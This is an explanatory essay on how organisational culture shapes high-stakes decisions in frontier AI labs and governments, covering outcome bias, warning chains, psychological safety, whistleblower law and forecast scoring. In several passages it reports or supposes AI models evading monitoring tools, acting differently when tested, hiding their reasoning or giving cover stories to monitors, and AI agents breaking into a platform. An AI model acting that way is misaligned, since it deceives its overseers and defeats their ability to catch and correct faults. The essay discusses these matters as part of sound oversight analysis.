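# Organisational culture and the quality of high-stakes decisions in frontier AI labs and governments

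## What counts as a good decision in an AI lab or a government

Organisational culture consists of the shared assumptions and habits that govern how people act when no rule applies. It matters most where the stakes are high and there are few rules, as in frontier AI. A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its managers and the officials who oversee it often make decisions with little precedent, and their mistakes could be large and hard to undo.

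A lab decides whether to start a training run, the long and costly computation that produces a new model. It separately decides whether its own staff may use the model before anyone outside does, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that comes before this internal deployment. The lab also decides whether to release the model, whether to tell the authorities or the public about a danger it has found, and whether to pause. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

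Governments can intervene against a model or its developer, require a licence, warn the public, or prepare for harm they may fail to prevent. They still have choices to make after passing a law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the choices California makes in implementing SB 53, its frontier AI law, will matter across the United States and abroad.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what builders and governments do, including whether a developer will hold a model back when something looks wrong. The essay rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with some fixed probability of disaster. This is a convenient view for someone who runs a lab, and Amodei offers it as part of the answer to whether to work in the field at all. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that people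 decide whether to hold a model back and can decide well or badly.

### Judging the decision apart from the result

Decision quality means how well someone made a choice given what they could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. Decision analysts regard this as elementary, and the psychologist Ward Edwards called a decision "a bet". A release can be careful and still end in disaster, or reckless and cause no harm.

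Most people find it hard to judge a decision without regard to its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated this case twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once with a death. On average they gave the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students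 whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than was in the questionnaire. To rule that out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment, in which 40 people rated decisions about simple gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also varied with the outcome of a gamble he had declined. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

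That last result applies to pauses. If a lab holds back a model and a rival then releases a similar one without visible harm, the pause will probably look timid, even if the lab had good reasons for it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike in 1988, most people in this much larger sample thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned towards thinking they shouldn't, and those 44 showed the bias too. So outcome bias looks partly like a mistake and partly like a sincere belief about how to judge people, which would make it harder to train away. Neither study asked company boards or regulators to judge the decisions, and reading a short story about a stranger's operation differs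 from reviewing one's own colleagues.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes can be legitimate evidence of a decision's quality. Someone who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a first sign of a bad decision. Outsiders who watch AI labs are often in that position, because they see a release and what followed but little of the reasoning. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. A run of similar decisions can also teach people the odds of a bad event, but only if the event is common enough to show up in the run.

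### What a clean record proves

Suppose a lab has released 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. Surgeons face the same puzzle when they report a series of operations without a death, and Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, worked through the arithmetic for them. If every operation carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of *n* operations without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

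(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The statistician James Hanley described this shortcut in 1983 as the "rule of three". For 30 releases the exact formula gives 9.5 per cent and the shortcut gives 10, so a record of 30 releases without a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of nearly one in ten per release. The lab would need about 300 clean releases to bring the bound down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. A lab that took a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe with every release would still have about a 55 per cent chance of getting through 30 of them without one.

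The 10 per cent bound is the highest risk that the record alone cannot exclude, not an estimate of the actual risk, and it is a poor number to use in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire there, and recommends that analysts use everything they know and carry the full range of uncertainty forward. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. Besides its count of disasters, a lab has test results, user reports and a history of smaller failures, which may justify an estimate far below 10 per cent, or one far above what the staff would like.

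The rule may also be too generous for AI, because it assumes that every release carries the same risk, but a lab's thirtieth model is usually much more capable than its first.

### Six elements of a decision

If results reveal so little, anyone judging a decision needs to examine something that already existed when it was made. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) divides any decision into six elements: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action.

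When a lab decides whether to release a model, the frame is the question it sets out to answer. "Is the model ready for Thursday?" is a different question from "Should anyone outside the company have this model?" The alternatives might include delaying the release or giving access to a few vetted customers. Information is what the lab knows and believes, such as its test results and how far it trusts them. Values determine how much revenue or speed the lab would give up to lower the chance of harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Reasoning combines these into a choice, and commitment means that someone will act on that choice, even if it is not to release the model.

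*Requirements of Decision Quality* (Strategic Decisions Group, 2016) compares the six requirements to a chain, because a decision is only as good as its weakest link. Even excellent testing does not make a decision good if nobody considered waiting. This is a consultancy's rule of thumb, not backed here by any experiment, but it guards against the common temptation to do more of whatever the organisation already does well.

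Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) turns the list into a rating from 0 to 100 per cent, for use before the choice is made. A score of 100 marks the point where further improvement would not be worthwhile, so the standard depends on the situation. An official who must warn the public within hours may score well on information with only a few facts, while a lab that could easily wait a month for a better test, but doesn't, may score badly even with a long report.

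All this assumes that people know they are deciding something. When they don't, they fall back on habit. Moss, Clayton and Green, in an essay on improving decisions in powerful institutions, point out that many important decisions happen without anyone acknowledging them. For example, staff at an AI lab could come to rely on a new model before anyone has discussed whether to use it internally. Similarly, an agency that never discusses whether to issue a warning has, in effect, chosen not to issue one.

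### Culture, and safety culture

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein spent decades on what those habits rest on. Schein (1984), in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, already urged researchers to dig beneath what a visitor can see. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorts culture into three levels:

- **Artifacts** are whatever an observer can see, hear or feel: the offices, the organisation chart, the rituals, the published list of values.
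- **Espoused beliefs and values** are the principles and rules by which members describe the organisation to themselves and to others.
- **Basic assumptions** lie deepest. Members take them so much for granted that they dismiss anyone who doubts them as a foreigner or a crank.

Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of the Egyptian and Maya pyramids, which look alike but served different purposes. Espoused values can also mislead. Hewlett-Packard's official philosophy praised teamwork, but engineers in its computer division learned they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. A safety committee on a lab's organisation chart might constrain decisions or be a formality, and the chart doesn't show which. Survey measures of culture have the same problem.

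In Schein's account, a shared assumption starts as a leader's proposal. The group tries it, it works, and after enough repetitions people forget that it was ever a guess. Thirty releases without a catastrophe could easily turn "our testing is good enough" into an assumption that nobody debates any more, yet by the rule of three, that record alone excludes only risks above about 10 per cent per release.

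Safety culture is the part of organisational culture that affects how people notice, discuss and act on hazards. An expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its first report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply "But this is what we do already", and it included a set of questions for self-examination. It also applied the idea to governments, saying that a regulator needs staff, money, legal powers and freedom from undue interference, as well as a safety culture of its own.

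Discussions of culture can turn into blaming the people closest to an accident. The group later had to correct its account of Chernobyl because its first report had emphasised what the operators did. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and described deficiencies in how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety.

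Many writers on AI have borrowed the concept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* reviews this literature and lists a strong safety culture inside organisations among its central recommendations. Writers disagree about how much culture can do alone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development (2026)* cites Boeing, where engineers knew the risks but the company's culture overrode them under commercial pressure, and concludes that internal culture needs independent external oversight. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a property of a whole system of people, incentives and machines, which takes continual effort and which no single practice can deliver. They also reject worry about disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from the systems in use now, though one can disagree with them about that and still accept their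 point about organisations.

The most visible artifact of safety culture in this industry is the frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. Most of these policies set thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or risk at which the lab must take a stated action. In the version METR describes, for example, OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, but SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

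In Schein's terms, a safety framework is an artifact that states an organisation's espoused values, which may differ from what people do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gives eight of twelve companies 10 per cent or less for risk culture, but it grades their documents rather than their behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* therefore recommends that auditors check whether an organisation actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

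### From a warning to a lesson

Suppose a tester at a lab notices, two weeks before a launch, that the new model sometimes gets around a monitoring tool. The warning has to reach someone who can act on it, and people may soften it as they pass it on. Analysts then have to estimate how often this happens and how bad it could get. A colleague who thinks the estimate is far too low may or may not say so. Someone with the authority to decide then approves, delays or stops the launch. Whether the organisation later learns from what happened affects how seriously people take the next tester who raises a concern.

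A ministry deciding whether to intervene goes through the same sequence of warning, estimate, dissent, approval and learning. These stages supply the six elements of a good decision. For example, warnings and estimates provide the information, and new alternatives or better frames often come from dissent. A failure at an early stage is hard to repair later, because approvers cannot weigh a warning they never received.

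Incentives and rules set in advance both affect every stage. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to describe the problem mildly, and a manager has a reason not to ask again. If a threshold is already in place, the tester can know what to report and the approver can know when to stop before either feels the pressure of a deadline. But a threshold can also give everyone a reason to argue that the model has not quite reached it.

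## How warnings reach the people who decide

A tester who sees a new model get around a monitoring tool will probably not tell the chief executive directly. The tester tells a team lead, and the warning then passes to the head of evaluations, the head of safety, the executive in charge of the launch and finally the chief executive, which makes five handovers. A finding in a government laboratory may go through as many handovers before it reaches a minister.

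Suppose each person passes the warning on with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The warning gets lost two times out of three, even though everyone in the chain usually passes things on. If the tester also sends it along a second route, with five independent handovers of its own, the chance that at least one copy arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55.

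Shortening the route helps more. A single route with two handovers instead of five delivers the warning 64 per cent of the time. If the lab keeps the five-handover route and adds a direct line with one handover, the warning arrives 87 per cent of the time.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, and it is optimistic to assume that the two routes are independent. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, people on both routes may keep quiet for the same reason, and the second route adds much less. A warning can also arrive weakened. If each person conveys 80 per cent of how serious the problem is, only about a third of the seriousness reaches the chief executive, who may still feel fully informed.

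When most warnings never reach an executive, hearing nothing should reassure them only slightly. Suppose an executive starts with a 20 per cent chance that testers have found a serious fault, and only a third of such findings reach the executive. After hearing nothing, the executive should still put the chance at about 14 per cent.

Some filtering of warnings is useful. A chief executive who received every tester's doubts would soon stop reading them, and a manager may know that another team has already fixed a reported fault. But people also hold back warnings for reasons that have little to do with how important they are.

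### Why people hold back bad news

Most people dislike giving bad news, even when they didn't cause it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Participants learned that another volunteer should call home at once about either very good or very bad news. They tended to mention that the news was good, but when it was bad they more often passed on only the request to call. A team lead who reports a fault in the team's own model has much more reason to hesitate than these participants, who had not caused the news and had nothing to lose by telling it.

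Employees also worry about what will happen to them if they speak up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Open punishment is rare enough that many people never see it, but they can still imagine that speaking up would make their next performance review less friendly.

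A warning can also lose its force when everyone passes it on in good faith, because summaries drop uncertainty even when each one is a defensible way to shorten the last. Suppose the tester writes, "The model evaded the monitor in 3 of 200 runs, but we tried only one monitor, and the model may have noticed the test." The team lead shortens this to "evasion rate of 1.5 per cent", the head of evaluations shortens that to "low evasion rate", and the launch document has a green box next to the word "monitoring".

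Something similar happened at NASA in January 2003, after a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers presented slides on the possible damage. The title of one slide referred to "conservatism" in the test data, which sounded reassuring. In small type near the bottom, the engineers noted that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces used in tests. The accident investigators later said that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

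Britain's intelligence committee warned in its assessments that its evidence on Iraq's weapons was limited. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the dossier the government published before the war did not make those warnings clear enough, and called this a serious weakness.

### How organisations treat the messenger

The sociologist Ron Westrum argued that how an organisation handles information reveals a lot about it. In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), he described three types of culture, each reflecting what the organisation's leaders care about most.

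| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' main concern | Personal power | Rules and departmental turf | The mission |
| Treatment of messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Avoided | Narrow | Shared |
| Contact between departments | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Judge who broke the rules | Inquire into the cause |

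In a pathological organisation, a tester who finds a problem keeps quiet out of fear. In a bureaucratic one, the tester can safely file the correct form, but it then sits in an office whose staff think the matter is someone else's job. In a generative one, managers teach testers what to look for and whom to tell, and seek out news that hasn't reached them.

These are ideal types, and a real organisation rarely fits one throughout. A lab could be generative about software bugs, which everybody wants to fix, but bureaucratic about evidence that might delay a launch. A ministry might welcome technical warnings but punish people who raise politically awkward ones. If a warning has to pass through five managers, one who punishes people for bringing bad news can stop it, even if the other four would pass it on.

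### Why better teams may report more errors

The organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson discovered the importance of speaking up partly by accident. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight nursing units in two hospitals and expected the better teams to make fewer drug errors. Investigators spent about six months counting errors from patients' charts and what staff told them, and unit members filled in a survey about their team and its manager.

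Detected error rates differed about tenfold between units, and the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates. Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about their errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units, interviewed staff, and ranked the units by how open they seemed. This ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors.

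Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that staff hid. The interviews make Edmondson's explanation plausible, but they don't rule out that some of the well-run units really did make more mistakes. Still, anyone who compares AI labs by the number of incidents they report faces the same ambiguity. A lab with few reports may have safe models, or its staff may have learned not to report. A regulator that rewards low counts could therefore discourage staff from reporting incidents.

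Edmondson went on to study psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against the speaker. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Team members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also reported how often their team engaged in what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback or discussing errors. People outside the team who used or oversaw its work rated its performance.

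Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, and that learning behaviour accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. The result on confidence matters for AI labs, which have many confident teams.

The outside ratings make the result more reliable than it would be if people had only rated themselves. But a survey at one company cannot show whether feeling safe improved a team's work or the team felt safe because its work was already going well. The result is also hard to apply to warnings, because psychological safety describes a single team and a warning has to pass through several. The tester may feel safe with a team lead who is afraid of the vice-president.

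### Facts that never come up in the meeting

Even people who aren't afraid to speak up can fail to share what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in their 1985 paper *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points, and the others had four each.

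Stasser and Titus asked groups of four to choose between candidates. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only a few of that candidate's good points, though the four together still had all the information. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate. Researchers call this division of information a hidden profile, because people can identify the best option only by combining what they each know.

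Simple chance explains part of the failure. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time. A fact that all four know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 0.76.

Members therefore mostly discuss what they all already knew. They also arrive with opinions based on their own partial information, so they have less reason to look for anything that would change their minds.

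Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile, where the facts needed for the right answer were split among members, were eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Members mentioned more of the facts they all shared than of the unshared ones, by two standard deviations. Groups that brought up more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Whether members talked face to face or by computer made no difference, so a lab probably cannot solve the problem just by moving the discussion into a shared document.

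A meeting about releasing a model could easily contain a hidden profile. Everyone has seen the benchmark scores, but only the security lead knows about a strange login, only one evaluator has seen the model behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and only one person from customer support has read three odd complaints. None of these facts would stop a launch alone, but together they might.

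The experiments simplify the problem. The researchers set tasks with a correct answer and gave each group, collectively, the facts to find it. The participants were students, mostly strangers to one another, with little at stake. Colleagues at a lab know who works on what and can ask, but they also have deadlines and bosses, which the students did not, so it is hard to say whether real meetings do better or worse than the experimental groups.

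### Speaking up in AI labs

AI companies have sometimes given employees direct financial reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so but should have. If so, information about a policy that discouraged staff from criticising OpenAI had not reached its chief executive.

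In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

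The companies have since moved away from such exit terms, but disputes over dismissals continue. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI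 risks* (2026). Korbak said he had learned that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

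The public evidence does not settle who is right. A lab has good reasons to guard some information, even from people with good intentions, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing valuable safety work. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Colleagues who have to talk to outside evaluators probably haven't seen the investigation file, so unless OpenAI tells them exactly what was prohibited, the cautious ones will share much less than the rules allow.

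Some staff have taken their doubts to the press. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

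In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Amodei announced Anthropic's pause six days after the article, but nothing public shows whether the staff's doubts led to it.

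Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there is a serious debate, but not what share of employees have these doubts, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article also doesn't suggest that executives have heard nothing of these concerns. Mills notes that leaders of both companies have spoken publicly about the risks, and that Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The complaint that executives are out of touch fits better with their having heard a much weakened warning than with their having heard none. It also fits with their having heard the full warning and disagreed.

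Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people who monitor them. If a model does this well enough, the tester has no warning to pass on, however open the organisation is.

A good survey could measure how common silence is. In October 2026 a marketing agency published a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern. To interpret that number, a reader would need to know who counted as an AI worker, how the agency found them, and how many people declined to answer. If 1,000 people receive a survey, 100 reply, and 82 of them say they stayed silent about a concern, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent.

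The wording of the question also matters, because a broad question would count people who once kept quiet about an ugly slide together with those who kept quiet about a dangerous model. It would help to ask only people who had had a serious safety concern whom they told, what happened next, and, if they kept quiet, why. The survey would also need a comparison group. Milliken and colleagues got a figure of 85 per cent from 40 employees in ordinary industries more than twenty years ago, so 82 per cent might be little evidence about AI in particular. Respondents also have to trust that their employer will never see their answers, or the most frightened will be missing from the results.

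### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws are meant to make passing on a warning less risky, and some also create a new channel for warnings. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) does both. It became law in September 2025 and added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

SB 53's whistleblower protections depend on who is reporting and what they report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a frontier developer is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. An employee can therefore tell the authorities that the company is ignoring its own safety framework or has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. When a danger involves no violation of the law, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing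 the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how large that group is, and it might include everyone in information security or only a few members of a safety team.

The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. Few testers could work out which side of such a line their finding falls on, and that uncertainty may keep them quiet.

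Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also set up an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. Like the direct line in the earlier calculation, this lets a concern reach the board without five managers agreeing to pass it on. But whoever writes the summary could leave out or soften the concern, and a model could launch before the board sees it.

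The tester's example shows how timing can weaken the law. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed, provided that it materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer then has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. If the tester discovers the deception two weeks before launch and no such harm is imminent, the developer can report it the day after launch and still meet the deadline.

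SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, though labs often hire them to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as a large developer. A lawsuit could cost the employer much more, since the employee can claim damages and the employer carries much of the burden of proof. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but considers the protection itself inadequate.

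The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, family members. Spouses often both work in AI, so retaliation against one can silence the other. Employers with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no adequate action or the danger is imminent.

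Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer officials' questions. The EU code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance with the act, counts reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law, so a grave danger that breaks no rule may fall outside it. It would probably also do little for an employee in San Francisco who works for an American lab under a Californian contract.

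The United States has no equivalent federal law for private AI employees. Federal employees are already protected when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so an evaluator at a government agency may have a firmer right to warn than one at a lab. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would extend a similar standard to the AI industry. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve the provisions in August.

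The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who take concerns to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a responsible person inside the company. Protection would not depend on a threshold of 50 casualties, and it would extend to reports of security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. Someone who wins a case would get their job back, double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

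The bill's text may leave a gap for early warnings. It covers reports of security lapses, violations of federal law, and a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. A tester who reports a danger before anyone has had a chance to respond might have to argue that the failure had already begun. Sayidali and colleagues read the bill more broadly, as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger, and a court might agree.

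Authorities also pass the warnings they receive from one agency to another. The California attorney general's hotline refers calls to whichever agency seems appropriate. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course. It recommends giving both offices access to specialists who can judge what a warning means.

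Going public can be quicker. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher spoke openly about AI escaping human control. But neither SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk nor the federal bill lists the press or the public as a covered recipient.

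## How organisations turn evidence into estimates

Once the tester's warning reaches someone with authority, that person needs to know how likely the fault is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. Many organisations answer in words such as "low risk". Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis at the CIA, discovered how little such words convey after a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

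A lab or ministry that uses numbers can be just as wrong, but at least someone can check later how wrong it was.

### Scoring estimates

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, for example, checked whether outcomes that a crowd had rated at 0.20 occurred about 20 per cent of the time, those rated at 0.30 about 30 per cent of the time, and so on.

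In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of

(*p* − *o*)².

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose two analysts at a lab forecast whether outsiders will break each of five new safeguards within a month, and outsiders break only the first.

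| Safeguard | Broken? | Analyst A | Squared error | Analyst B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.032 |

Analyst A is perfectly calibrated here, since one safeguard in five broke, but only Analyst B can tell which one to repair. A third analyst who gave every safeguard a 1 per cent chance of breaking would score 0.196, worse than both.

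Five questions are far too few to judge anyone, and even a long record is little help in judging how well someone estimates the risk of the disasters that matter most. If one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. The tenfold difference between their estimates could decide whether the lab releases a model, yet their scores would barely differ even after hundreds of releases. A lab can instead score its staff on more common events, such as broken safeguards, and give more weight to those who did well when it estimates rare ones. This assumes the skill carries over, which is hard to test, but it seems better than listening to whoever is most senior.

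### Bias and noise

Errors can lean in one direction, which is bias, or scatter, which is noise. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose several teams estimate the same risk. Their estimates are 6 percentage points too low on average (the bias) and have a standard deviation of 8 points (the noise). The mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. Halving the bias would reduce it to 73, and halving the noise would reduce it to 52.

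People who forecast their own projects tend to be biased. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that scientists in charge of trials gave them, on average, a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but only 13 per cent did. They gave a 79 per cent chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 43 per cent of trials did. The scientists' Brier score for finishing on time was 0.52, so they would have done much better by answering 50 per cent every time.

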